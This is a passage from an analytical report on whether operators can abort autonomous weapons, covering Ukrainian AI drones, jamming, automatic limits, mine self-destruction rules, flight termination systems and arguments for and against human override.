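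A pilot can still abort an Underdog attack if the link holds. In a test in western Ukraine that the New York Times reporter watched, the pilot locked an unarmed drone on to a moving car, took his hands off the controls and let it dive. Twice he took back control just before impact and steered away. But the conditions were easy. It was daylight, the car was alone and less than a mile away when the first dive began, and nothing blocked the drone's view. Where pilots most need terminal guidance, jamming is likely to prevent them from aborting.

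Most of these weapons still depend on a person to select the target. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported in June that pilots flew Ukraine's drones by hand until the final approach, and that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily. One exception is the Hornet drone, which can select a truck or armoured vehicle by itself, even with no connection to its pilot, according to George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. That makes it close to fail-deadly. Nine of 13 Hornet strikes on video took place more than 80 kilometres from the front line. Few Ukrainian vehicles would be at risk that far behind Russian lines, but civilian trucks might be.

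According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, the Russian drone that killed three people at Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones had no antennas, so they could not have received a stop command either.

Fibre-optic control instead protects the link. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it, which carries the picture back and the commands out. This link emits no radio signal, and jammers cannot interrupt it. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (July 2026) reported that fibre-optic FPV drones were already in use around Kharkiv and that Russia was testing a fibre-optic version of the Molniya, the type used at Zaporizhzhia. A pilot with an intact fibre can see the target and call off the attack until the last moment. But the fibre can snag or break, its length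 limits the drone's range, and the stop command still passes through the drone's computer.

### Giving an abort path a score

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scoring scheme for cyber weapons that includes the ability to abort. A weapon gets 0 if it has no abort path, 0.5 if aborting depends on a channel that may be unavailable during the operation, and 1 if a designated operator can abort at any time. On this scale, the Zaporizhzhia drones would get 0 and most radio-controlled weapons about 0.5.

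The abort score makes up 30 percent of an overall score for human control, more than any of the other four components. Nayak and colleagues say they found no published basis for the weights and call the 30 percent a design choice. A weapon with no abort path but perfect scores on the other four components would still score 0.70 out of 1. They therefore also require a minimum score on each component, which is about 0.93 for the abort score.

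The middle of the scale is a bigger problem for physical weapons because it covers any link that depends on a channel that may be unavailable, whether the link fails once a year or the enemy jams it every day. Scorers can choose values in between, but the scheme gives little guidance on how. The scheme also scores the time available for intervention separately, at 10 percent of the total. A link that always worked but took three seconds could therefore get full marks for its abort path, even though it would have been too slow to save the church.

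### One operator and many drones

A reliable link does little to help an operator stop a weapon if they are watching a different one. Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian firm Sine Engineering, lets one operator manage dozens of drones at once, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*. Other software lets pilots pass control of a drone to one another, which can spread the work but may also leave it unclear who should stop a drone that goes wrong.

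In a 2007 study by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent targets. With 16 missiles, their performance and situational awareness fell significantly. The results suggested that performance begins to suffer when operators are busy more than about 70 percent of the time. However, these operators knew they would have to redirect missiles. Watching for a rare malfunction is a different task, and Hawley's work on the Patriot suggests that people do it badly.

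A simple calculation shows the limits of an operator's attention. Suppose an operator checks each drone in turn for three seconds, roughly the minimum ARI says people need for a basic understanding of a situation. The table gives the chance that the operator starts looking at a particular drone during its final dive, for the two dive durations calculated above for Underdog.

| Drones per operator | Time between looks at the same drone | Chance of catching a 14-second dive | Chance of catching a 72-second dive |
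|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 seconds | 93% | 100% |
| 10 | 30 seconds | 47% | 100% |
| 20 | 60 seconds | 23% | 100% |
| 40 | 120 seconds | 12% | 60% |

These figures are optimistic, because a look that begins in the last second of a dive comes too late. They also hold only if the drones dive at different times. If 20 drones dive together for 14 seconds, the operator can check only four of them properly before they hit.

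Software could direct the operator to the drone that most needs attention, but only if it detected that something was wrong. If the drones' software has mistaken a bus for a troop carrier, it may raise no alarm. A single command that stopped every drone would save the operator from dealing with them one by one. But it would also cancel the attacks that were going well, so the operator would need stronger evidence before using it. An enemy would also have more to gain from forging it than from forging a command to stop one drone.

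### Would cutting the link prevent hacking?

Every link gives an enemy a possible way into a weapon, but Scharre rejects the argument that a weapon is safer without one, calling full autonomy "a strange choice" for anyone worried about hacking. Cutting the link closes only one route, because malware can also reach a weapon during maintenance, for instance on a USB drive. It also removes any chance of retaking control if the weapon goes wrong. An enemy would be somewhat less likely to get in, but could do far more damage after doing so.

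His reply is weakest where the hacker comes in through the link itself, since that hacker may disable the stop as well. Suppose this always happens. Let *x* be the chance per mission of a hack through the link, *f* the chance of any other serious failure, including malware from maintenance, and *s* the share of the harm from those other failures that an operator with a link could prevent. If every failure would do the same harm when nobody stops it, keeping the link reduces the expected harm when

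**x < f × s**

If other failures occur on one mission in 1,000 and the operator can prevent half of the harm, the link is worth keeping as long as it adds less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of a hack per mission. But a hacker would probably aim for the worst possible result, and if a hack does five times as much harm as an ordinary failure, the limit falls to 1 in 10,000. The argument for cutting the link is strongest for a weapon that rarely fails in other ways, or whose operator would be too slow to help. For a new weapon with untested software and an attentive operator, Scharre's conclusion is much more likely to be right.

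In Ukraine, jamming has done more than hacking to push designers towards weapons that can attack without a link. A weapon that has to avoid detection could carry a receiver but no transmitter, so that it gives off no signal but can still accept an authenticated stop from an operator watching through another drone. A jammer might block that command too, but the operator would at least have a chance to send it. At Borysivka, the second drone's camera was still working after the Bumblebee had lost its link.

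## Limits that stop the weapon without an operator

A weapon can also carry limits that end an attack when no command reaches it. Scharre divides control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict what it will do in a given place and the ability to correct it when it does something else. An override lets an operator correct the weapon, while a limit makes it more predictable. A commander who can't say which truck a drone will attack may still know that it won't attack anything after six o'clock or north of the river. In the damage formula, a cap on ammunition reduces the number of attacks a failing weapon can make, and a time limit sets a maximum stopping time.

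| Limit | What triggers it | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | A clock reaches a set time | Ends the search or disarms the weapon | Someone sets the wrong time, or the situation changes before the time is up |
| Area limit | The weapon's measured position crosses a boundary | Turns the weapon back, holds its fire or destroys it | False satellite signals give it the wrong position |
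| Cap on rounds or engagements | A counter reaches a set number | Holds fire until a person allows more | A real attack uses up the allowance |
| No-fire sector | The gun points in a blocked direction | Blocks the firing circuit | The gun's measured direction is wrong, or friendly forces are outside the sector |
| Self-destruction | Usually a timer runs out | Blows up the munition | The timer or fuze fails and leaves a live explosive |
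| Self-deactivation | A vital part, such as a battery, runs down | Leaves the munition unable to work | The part lasts too long, or the remaining explosive goes off when disturbed |
| Independent monitor | A separate sensor reading leaves set bounds | Cuts power, holds fire or destroys the vehicle | It measures the wrong thing or shares the weapon's fault |

Many of these failures can happen without any part breaking. Scharre gives the everyday example of an alarm clock set to p.m. instead of a.m., which works perfectly but rings 12 hours late. Someone could make the same mistake when setting a weapon's time limit.

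An area limit depends on accurate navigation. Suppose a commander draws a boundary 500 metres short of a village, and false satellite signals shift a drone's apparent position by a kilometre. The drone may be over the houses while its computer shows it well inside the boundary. To protect the village, the boundary has to be further away than the largest likely navigation error plus the distance the drone covers while turning back. That distance is about 280 metres if the turn takes ten seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. The limit also has to apply to the target's position, because a drone inside the boundary can fire a missile at something beyond it.

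A cap on the number of shots can stop a weapon faster than any crew. The imaginary missile battery described earlier had 16 interceptors and launched one every five seconds. If it had to stop after every four until a person released the next four, a crew that noticed nothing for 80 seconds would lose four interceptors to the fault instead of 16. A cap of 300 rounds would stop a Phalanx after four seconds of continuous fire, with 81 percent of its ammunition left. But if six real missiles were coming, the battery would stop with two still to engage. The crew would have to release more interceptors under pressure, and if they came to do so by habit, the cap would provide very little protection.

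No-fire sectors best protect things that don't move relative to the gun, such as the ship's own mast. A fixed sector would not have protected the USS Iwo Jima, which another ship's Phalanx hit in 1989. C-RAM's software zones move with friendly aircraft, but they depend on the system tracking each aircraft correctly.

### Torpedoes that miss and mines that expire

The law of war has required some of these limits for more than a century. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 forbids torpedoes "which do not become harmless when they have missed their mark". It also requires anchored contact mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and unanchored ones to become harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases ...". The time limit for unanchored mines begins when human control ends, much as a fail-safe weapon changes its behaviour when it loses its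 link.

The convention has had little direct legal force. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a history of the treaty, it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, and it covers only mines that explode on contact, not modern mines that sense a passing ship. The article still concludes that the convention has influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally.

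*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets numerical standards for mines on land. It defines a self-destruction mechanism as an automatic one that "secures the destruction of the munition". Self-deactivation makes the munition inoperable through "the irreversible exhaustion of a component", such as a battery. Antipersonnel mines scattered by aircraft, artillery or rockets must have both. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

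If the self-destruction mechanism only just meets its standard, 100 out of 1,000 mines remain after the first month, and self-deactivation has to disable 99 of them. That is a reasonable requirement if the two mechanisms fail for different reasons. It is much harder to meet if the same cause makes both fail, for instance if cold stops the timer and also slows the battery's decay.

The Protocol is weaker on scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need such devices only "to the extent feasible" and with no numerical standard. Hand-laid antipersonnel mines don't need them if soldiers fence, mark and monitor the area and clear the mines before leaving. For those mines, the treaty accepts human supervision as an alternative to an automatic limit. It also forbids a self-deactivating mine from having an anti-handling device, which explodes when somebody tampers with the mine, if that device can keep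 working after the mine has deactivated. A similar rule would make sense for uncrewed vehicles that defend themselves against tampering, so that a technician can safely collect one that has stopped working.

### The mines in Kuwait

The 1991 Gulf War was a messy test of such limits in combat. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, says that American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines, with timers set to four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Department of Defense said the mines self-destructed 99.99 percent of the time, which implies about 12 failures. A contractor reported finding 1,977 failed mines in the one sector it cleared, out of seven on the Kuwaiti battlefield.

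The contractor counted 1,977 failures in a single sector, about 1.7 percent of all the mines used and some 165 times the expected number. However, that count includes 746 antitank mines of a type that the military has no record of firing. Without them, 1,231 failures remain, roughly 100 times the expected number.

The Department of Defense objected that GAO's draft confused unexploded ordnance with landmines and so implied too high a failure rate. But GAO's published figures list the mines separately from the almost 118,000 other unexploded submunitions that the contractor found. GAO also noted that the department offered no alternative data, and that the department's own project manager for mines had visited the clearance operation and considered its records thorough and accurate. Some military experts suggested that troops had used many thousands more mines than they recorded, which would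 lower the failure rate. The evidence supports a rate far above 0.01 percent, but not a precise figure.

It also does not settle whether the mines would have met the Protocol's standards, which came five years later. A failure rate of 1.7 percent would be below the 10 percent limit, but it leaves out the mines in the other six sectors and in Iraq. The standard of one in 1,000 concerns mines that still function, and nobody tested whether the mines in Kuwait did. The clearance teams treated them as hazardous, and some members believed they had experienced mines exploding with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war.

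The department based its confidence on tests of almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground over 14 years, which left no live mines. With no failures in that many trials, the true failure rate in the same conditions is very probably below 1 in 22,000. But the mines in Kuwait landed in other conditions. According to Army manuals and reports cited by GAO, reliability falls on sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces. GAO also cites a 1998 manual, according to which 2 to 5 percent of scattered mines fail to self-destruct as intended.

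An Army study from 2000 found still higher dud rates for one antitank mine, more than 7 percent with a short timer and more than 10 percent with a long one. Some duds may be harmless, however. In a test of another system, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, but the test produced only one hazardous dud. Because nobody can tell from a distance whether a dud is hazardous, bomb disposal teams wait 22 days before dealing with mines whose longest timer is 15 days.

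### Why a rocket's destruct system is separate

Independent monitors are well established on test and launch ranges. If a rocket strays towards people, a flight termination system ends the flight, often by destroying the rocket. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground watches the rocket's track and sends the command by radio, so the system is a remote override. Simpson's *Autonomous Flight Safety System* describes an automatic version that NASA developed. A self-contained unit on the rocket checks its position against rules written by range safety officials and determines whether to end the flight. The unit has duplicate processors and navigates with both satellite signals and inertial sensors, which measure the rocket's own movements. It needs no command from the ground, so jamming the command link can't stop it, and the range saves the cost of remote radars and command stations.

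Engineers keep flight termination separate from guidance so that it still works when guidance fails. If a rocket is heading for a town because its guidance system has the wrong position, that system will calculate that the rocket is on course. A termination system that used the same position would make the same error and would not end the flight.

American launch rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) required at least two independent sources of position data, at least one of them independent of the vehicle's guidance. The termination system also had to keep working when any other system on the rocket failed, and it could share a component only if the operator showed that sharing would not make it less reliable. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence. Proving that by testing alone would take about 3,000 consecutive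 trials without a failure, and the rules called for a statistical model.

A drone could have a monitor of the same kind, with its own navigation and its own switch in the firing circuit. One navigation source would have to work without satellite signals, because the same false signals could fool two satellite receivers. Deciding what to monitor is harder. A rocket's distance from its planned path is easy to measure, and once the rocket is heading for a town, destroying it is almost always right, but a drone that attacks a bus may be where its commander sent it. Destroying a stray drone over a town may also drop its warhead on somebody.

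### Trading halts

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to monitor a whole market. During the 2010 flash crash, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a major stock index future for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. The crash had not triggered the existing market-wide halts, and regulators soon added five-minute pauses for individual shares whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Under the present market-wide rule, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 index normally stops trading for 15 minutes, without anyone first having to work out why prices are falling.

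Scharre's objection still applies, because no authority can halt both sides in a war. Trading mistakes are also partly reversible, unlike missile strikes. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

A known threshold can also change how people behave. China introduced market-wide trading halts on 4 January 2016. Trading stopped that day and again on 7 January, and regulators suspended the scheme after finding that some investors had hurried to sell before the next halt. An enemy who learned that a battery stopped after four launches could send four cheap decoys before the real missile.

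The comparison is stronger within one side's own forces, because a commander has authority over every battery. Headquarters could set all the batteries to hold fire automatically if they reported more targets in ten minutes than other sensors could account for. This might catch a software fault spreading through many batteries at once. It would not have prevented the Patriot's two shoot-downs of friendly aircraft in 2003, because they happened ten days apart.

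### The case for a machine that halts itself

Most of these examples still rely on a person to notice the failure at some point. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that the machine should sometimes stop itself first and summon a person afterwards. A stop is needed when ordinary safeguards have already failed, and Perez, like Hawley, considers the person watching to be the weakest part of the system. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, writes mainly about AI agents rather than weapons, but the argument applies to any dangerous machine.

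His examples show that people may not intervene even when they have a working way to do so. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he later died. Airline pilots, who are trained and have strong reasons to be careful, break off only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, even though the rules require it.

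Chemical plants already work largely as Perez recommends. If pressure or temperature crosses a threshold, an automatic system shuts the process down in a fixed order, and in a common design a loss of power or signal also triggers the shutdown. Perez also discusses proposals for computer chips that stop working unless somebody regularly renews their authorisation. A weapon's permission to attack could expire in the same way. If permission had run out 15 minutes after the first shot, the fail-deadly drone in the previous section would have fired two missiles at friendly vehicles instead of four. However, an enemy could disarm the drone by jamming it until its permission expired.

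The long delay aboard the USS Gettysburg supports this argument. American policy is broadly consistent with it, requiring an autonomous weapon to end an engagement or get input from the operator if it can't complete the engagement as intended.

Perez also describes how automatic stops fail. They do nothing if their trigger never fires. In 2004, gas from a corroded underground pipe leaked into a Glasgow factory basement that had no gas detector, and exploded. Attackers can also target the safety system. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

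A stopped machine may not be safe either. In July 2013 a train loaded with crude oil was parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. After a fire in the locomotive, firefighters shut the engine down as railway instructions directed, which left nothing to keep the air brakes pressurised. The train rolled into the town and 47 people died. The safe state for a weapon depends on what the weapon is and where it is being used. A gun on a quiet range can stop, but a drone has to land, crash or fly somewhere, and a ship's gun that halts during a missile attack puts its own crew in danger. Perez accepts that a good design has to weigh the risk of stopping too much against that of stopping too little. That balance favours a machine that stops itself readily when the machine is a search drone far from any battle, but often not when it is a ship's last line of defence.

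### Errors inside the limits

The more basic objection is that designers can write a trigger only for a failure they have imagined. Scharre calls autonomous systems brittle, meaning that they do exactly what they were programmed to do even when the situation has made it wrong. A person may notice, without having a rule for it, that something makes no sense, as Petrov did when the Soviet warning system showed only five American missiles. Timers, boundaries and counters can't do that. Most limits on time, area or ammunition would not have stopped the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado, because it was in its assigned place, on duty, and firing its first missile at the aircraft.

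But a limit also works when nobody understands the failure, which is its great advantage over an operator. Suppose a fault makes the imaginary missile battery fire at friendly aircraft, and its crew has an even chance of noticing within ten seconds, after two launches, and otherwise never notices. The average number of wrongful launches would then be:

| | No operator | Operator who notices half the time |
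|---|---|---|
| No cap | 16 | 9 |
| Cap of four launches | 4 | 3 |

In this example, the cap prevents more harm than the operator does, and adding an operator to the cap prevents only a little more. The operator matters more once the battery reaches its cap, because somebody has to decide whether to release the next four interceptors. The counter doesn't show whether the last four hit enemies or friends. If the battery resets itself, or the crew resets it without investigating, the same fault can fire up to four more interceptors. A cap is therefore most useful when the pause gives a person enough time and information to find the error.

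No cap on repeated attacks can prevent the first one. The drone at Zaporizhzhia could attack only once, and it killed three people.

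## What remains when no human can intervene

An operator who can stop a weapon may catch a failure that nobody planned for, which no timer or boundary can do. A weapon beyond every operator's reach lacks that protection. The reasoning has three premises:

1. Any type of weapon in use for long enough will sometimes fail.
2. A failing weapon can go on doing harm until something halts it.
3. A fully autonomous weapon has no operator who can halt it in time.

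If all three are true, a military that uses fully autonomous weapons will sometimes face a failure that no operator can stop. The harm may still be limited, because a weapon stops when it runs out of ammunition or fuel.

Few people dispute that failures will occur. Perrow's theory of normal accidents gives one reason to expect them. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, US Army strategist Deveraux (2026) urges the US military to prepare for using autonomous weapons, but accepts that missions with them will inevitably produce an incident.

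The premise that operators can't intervene is true by definition, because Scharre calls a weapon fully autonomous when nobody can observe it and correct it in time. The premise therefore doesn't help identify which weapons are fully autonomous. Scharre gives the example of a household thermostat, which runs fully autonomously while its owner is out. If the owner can watch and adjust it from a phone, it is supervised, but only while the owner is looking. A drone could likewise go from supervised to fully autonomous within a minute, with no change to its software.

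### Weapons that fit the definition

In the 1980s the US Navy developed a version of its Tomahawk missile to attack ships beyond the horizon. The crew would fire it towards the area where an enemy ship was likely to be, where the missile would switch on its radar, search for a ship and attack it. Scharre has called it the first operational fully autonomous weapon. According to Deveraux, the Navy never fired one at an enemy.

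The Mark 60 CAPTOR, a Cold War mine, lay on the seabed and listened for submarines. When it detected one, it launched a torpedo, but it ignored surface ships. It was meant to keep Soviet submarines out of the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom.

The Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia, which had no antennas, also fit the definition, and so does the Harpy if its operators can't recall it. Other cases are less clear. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose its target with the help of a map a person had drawn. Choosing a target meets only half of the definition. If an operator was watching and could have called off the strike, the drone was a supervised weapon.

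The Tomahawk, the CAPTOR, the Harpy and the Zaporizhzhia drones could each attack only once. Nobody could stop a mistaken attack, but a single faulty weapon could not repeat it. Scharre worries more about a reusable drone with several missiles, which was hypothetical when he wrote in 2016.

### Five cases at the boundary

Many weapons have a stop control that works only in some conditions. In the table, "on paper" means the control exists but the operator has little chance of using it effectively.

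| Case | Can the operator stop one attack? | Can the operator stop further attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone whose link the enemy is jamming | On paper | On paper |
| One person supervising 500 drones | On paper | In practice, if one command halts them all |
| Defence that fires faster than people react | Not at all | In practice, if there are pauses between attacks |
| Undersea vehicle in contact once a week | Not at all between contacts | In practice, if the attacks are days apart |
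| Working stop button, no picture of events | On paper | On paper, unless somebody else raises the alarm |

An operator regains control of a jammed drone when the jamming stops, but how often the link works can be a badly misleading measure of the override. Suppose a drone has a working link for 50 minutes of a one-hour flight and loses it for the ten minutes it spends over enemy troops. The link works 83 percent of the time, but if every attack takes place in those ten minutes, the operator can't stop any of them. ARI similarly argues that autonomy in general is most useful in the conditions where the technology is most fragile and a human fail-safe is "structurally absent". Even a clear link may not be enough, because a software "kill switch" also requires a weapon that still responds to commands (Defense One, 2015).

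The case of 500 drones is plausible. *Рои автономных дронов с ИИ способны в ближайшее время стать массовым оружием* (Карпенко, 2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an article in The Times, reports that at least six European companies have tested systems that let one person control 18 drones. American contractors have shown networks of more than 100 drones, and the Pentagon is working on a "swarm of swarms" of up to 500.

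An operator who spends three seconds checking each of 500 drones takes 25 minutes to check them all, and has about a 5 percent chance of catching a given drone's 72-second dive. A stop button for each drone would be nearly useless, so the operator would have to rely on a single command that halts them all.

For the operator, the number of separate decisions matters more than the number of drones. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) describes a demonstration on a Maryland farm in which an operator for the company Auterion marked five spots on the image of an old British tank, lifted a red cover and pressed one button. Five drones carrying chalk instead of explosives then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank one after another. The operator had only one target to check. An operator might also be able to manage 500 drones attacking one convoy, but not 500 drones that each search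 for their own target.

A person cannot stop an individual shot from a very fast defence system. Scharre compares this to chess, where teams of a human and a computer once played better than either alone. In games that allowed only 30 to 60 seconds a move, however, the human added nothing and could even introduce mistakes. An operator who cannot improve individual shots can still stop a weapon from repeating a mistake. If a faulty system on an armoured vehicle fires at a harmless object every ten minutes, the crew can switch it off after the first shot, although they could not have prevented that shot.

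Whether the undersea vehicle's operators can intervene "in time" depends on how quickly a fault does harm as well as how often the vehicle makes contact. Suppose it carries six torpedoes, makes contact every seven days and develops a fault at a random moment. If the fault makes it attack one wrong ship a day, its operators will on average learn of the problem after three or four attacks and can save the remaining torpedoes, so the vehicle is in effect supervised, though slowly. If it attacks one wrong ship an hour, it will use all six torpedoes within six hours, with less than a 4 percent chance of making contact before then, so it is in effect fully autonomous.

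An operator who has a stop button but doesn't know what the system is doing has to guess whether to press it. Guessing wrong can be disastrous, as it was on Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot then disengaged. Within 11 seconds the pilots recognised that they had lost their airspeed readings, and the aircraft was still flying normally. They then misread what it was doing, made a series of errors and stalled it. All 228 people on board died.

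Stopping a gun takes less skill than flying an airliner, so a weapon's operator could follow a simple rule, such as stopping it whenever the picture disappears. An automatic limit could do the same thing faster. Without such a rule, the operator depends on someone else to report the failure, and the warning may come from the people under attack, as it did by radio aboard the USS Gettysburg.

### Four remaining remedies

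When nobody can reach a failing weapon, its owners can still stop further launches, wait for it to run out of fuel or ammunition, correct the fault before the next mission, or destroy it.

Withholding launches works best with single-use weapons, because each one needs a fresh decision, but it doesn't stop those already in the air. If a unit launches five Harpy-like munitions an hour and each searches for two and a half hours, about 12 are in the air at any time. After the unit stops launching, the last of them could attack up to two and a half hours later. Stopping also leaves the unit without that weapon, perhaps in the middle of a battle. And the unit has to learn of the failure before it knows to stop. Deveraux expects that many strikes deep in enemy territory would go unobserved and that headquarters might struggle to find out promptly what they had hit.

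Waiting is harmless only if no one is nearby, which is seldom the case in a war. Even if it never attacks anyone, a weapon that no longer responds to commands keeps people away, like Borrie's mad guard dog. Scharre calls this "accidental mining" because troops lose the use of the ground as if it were mined. A drone could close off a far larger area than a minefield, and troops may not know where it is. If it can stay airborne for 24 hours near the only supply road, the commander may have to close the road for a day or risk the trucks.

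Correcting the software protects people on later missions, but not those the weapon has already attacked. It also requires finding the cause. A drone that returns may carry a record of what its sensors detected, while a munition that explodes on its target usually destroys the evidence. Deveraux recommends that the military investigate each incident with technical experts and keep a shared database of mishaps, as it does for aviation.

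Faults in neural networks can be hard to correct, even with good records. These programs learn from examples instead of following written rules, so their designers may not know why they make an error. Scharre cites a study in which image-recognition networks classified patterns that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. An engineer could train a network to reject one such pattern without learning what else would fool it.

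Destroying the weapon is the only one of the four remedies that can stop it within minutes. The F-16 pilot who fired on a Patriot battery in 2003 showed that this is possible, although he could have killed the battery's crew. Attacking an uncrewed weapon carries less of that risk. But the attacker has to find the weapon, which is hard with a stealthy drone or a submarine, and may be in danger if it can defend itself. The attacker's own equipment may also block the attack, since it is normally built to prevent attacks on friendly forces. Shooting down one faulty drone is a reasonable plan, but if several hundred share the fault, destroying them would require a battle against one's own forces.

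### Judgment before launch

Deveraux argues that the debate pays too much attention to what an operator can do after activation. In his view, a human is always in the loop because people design the weapon, give it a mission, and decide when and where to use it. He quotes Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer who worked on AI ethics, as saying that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop".

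Deveraux points out that supervision of fast defensive weapons is often nominal, because operators trust the machine or have no time to question it. Their most important decisions come earlier, when they position the weapon, set its limits and turn it on. An army that wants to prevent mistakes would therefore do better to improve those decisions than to add a stop button that operators won't press in time.

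He proposes training and certifying operators, setting clear rules on which commanders may authorise a launch, placing restrictions on each mission, and requiring that incidents be investigated. Planners would complete a checklist covering flight paths, attack areas and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. Brigade or even battalion commanders could authorise the less controversial weapons, while a higher headquarters would control those sent deep into enemy territory.

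His best evidence is that militaries already use weapons they can't call back. Nobody can stop an artillery shell once it is fired, and some shells choose their own targets. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army used artillery rounds that each released two submunitions on parachutes. Each submunition scanned a circle about 150 metres across and fired at any vehicle it recognised. Together, the submunitions destroyed nearly 50 Iraqi vehicles. If soldiers may fire these rounds at a group of tanks, it is hard to see why the lack of a recall command should by itself rule out a drone.

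But the weapons in these precedents are tightly limited in what they can do. A circle 150 metres across covers less than two hectares. A drone searching an area ten kilometres by ten covers more than 5,000 times as much ground and has many more chances to meet something its designers did not consider. A mine can wait much longer than a shell can fly, but it stays where someone put it. Deveraux acknowledges that mines also kill people who are not enemies, which makes them an awkward model for a weapon without an operator.

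American experience with searching weapons also shows how much search area and duration matter. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small munition that could hunt for vehicles by itself, passed its tests, but the Pentagon never put it into service. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence whom Deveraux cites, said that leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area or mission length increased. They accepted other weapons that could not be recalled, but still considered the lack of recall relevant.

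Deveraux's own proposals often keep an override. He imagines an "aerial minefield" of circling munitions that operators could switch off to let friendly vehicles pass, which would be a great improvement on ordinary mines. He also describes a protective swarm of small drones that ram enemy drones while an operator with a tablet stands ready to end the mission. If enemy troops were about to overrun the unit, the commander could let the operator stop supervising and join the fight. Giving up supervision to gain another fighter is reasonable when the drones attack only other drones, but it would be much riskier if they could attack vehicles or people, because friendly soldiers would be close by.

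### Would a human make the weapon more lawful?

Heller, a professor of international law, goes further and argues that human control of weapons may make violations of the law of war more likely. Like Hawley, he cites automation bias and the difficulty of staying alert, and adds that operators check a machine less as it becomes more reliable. Warning them about its mistakes can make them distrust it when it is right.

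Heller draws on an experiment by Bruce Perrin, Barbara Barnett and Larry Walrath, published in 1993. Trained naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute simulations, using radar signals, flight schedules, radio messages and changes in height and speed. They neglected how common each kind of aircraft was and how reliable their sources were, and they remembered more of the evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. These findings weaken the case for relying on a ship's crew to catch mistakes by its air defence system.

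Heller supports what the engineer Mary Cummings calls "meaningful human certification" instead of human control during an attack. Before the battle, people would choose a lawful type of target and establish that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could. They would have time to gather information, consult others and think. Heller accepts that they would still have biases, but expects them to make fewer errors than people deciding under fire.

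Engineers who set a weapon's targeting criteria in advance have time to think, but they can still make bad decisions. Those who set the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were not under fire, yet the criteria were so broad that a British Tornado over Kuwait met them. An error made during certification also affects every copy of the weapon, whereas a tired operator may misjudge only one aircraft.

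Heller's evidence also bears more heavily on some parts of human control than on others. He takes his definition from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons. It requires a person to have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. Biases and short reaction times make the requirements for awareness and deliberation very hard to meet. They are a weaker objection to having an abort control. Deciding whether a distant aircraft is hostile takes fine judgment, but an operator who sees a drone attacking friendly trucks needs much less. (The Gettysburg's crew showed that even a plain warning is no guarantee.)

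Heller's comparison between soldiers and machines may also give different results for average harm and for the worst case. Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers wrongly kill ten people a month. An autonomous weapon doing the same job wrongly kills two, but each month there is also a 1 percent chance of a runaway failure that kills 500. The weapon then kills an average of seven people a month, so Heller would be right that it saves lives. If an operator could stop a runaway failure after 50 deaths, the average would fall to two and a half. The operator would be worth having unless mistaken interventions caused more than four and a half additional deaths a month. Heller shows that such mistakes happen, but not that they happen often enough to outweigh the benefit.

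### The case for someone who can step in

Scharre's argument rests on failures that nobody foresaw when certifying the weapon but that a person may still recognise, as Petrov did. Soldiers who received a radio order to attack their own side would probably dismiss it as an enemy trick, and a gunner given the coordinates of their own base would suspect an error.

American nuclear warning centres have had several false alarms. In 1979 someone left a training tape in a computer at the North American air defence command, and officers believed a Soviet attack was under way until early-warning radars showed otherwise. The next year a faulty computer chip produced another false alarm. Officials told the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that 2,200 Soviet missiles were coming, and he was about to call President Carter when the command discovered the mistake. Each time, people had a few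 minutes and another source of information to check. These cases support keeping a person involved where both are available, but they provide little evidence about a weapon that fires within a second.

McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, reaches a similar position through risk management. Automated systems tend to fail when they meet problems their developers did not prepare them for, and these can become "runaway" failures if no person can intervene. When deciding how to use a weapon, a military should therefore consider whether an operator could step in. But McFarland doesn't demand the same degree of control over every weapon. Armed forces already tolerate unmonitored mines and missiles that nobody can steer in flight.

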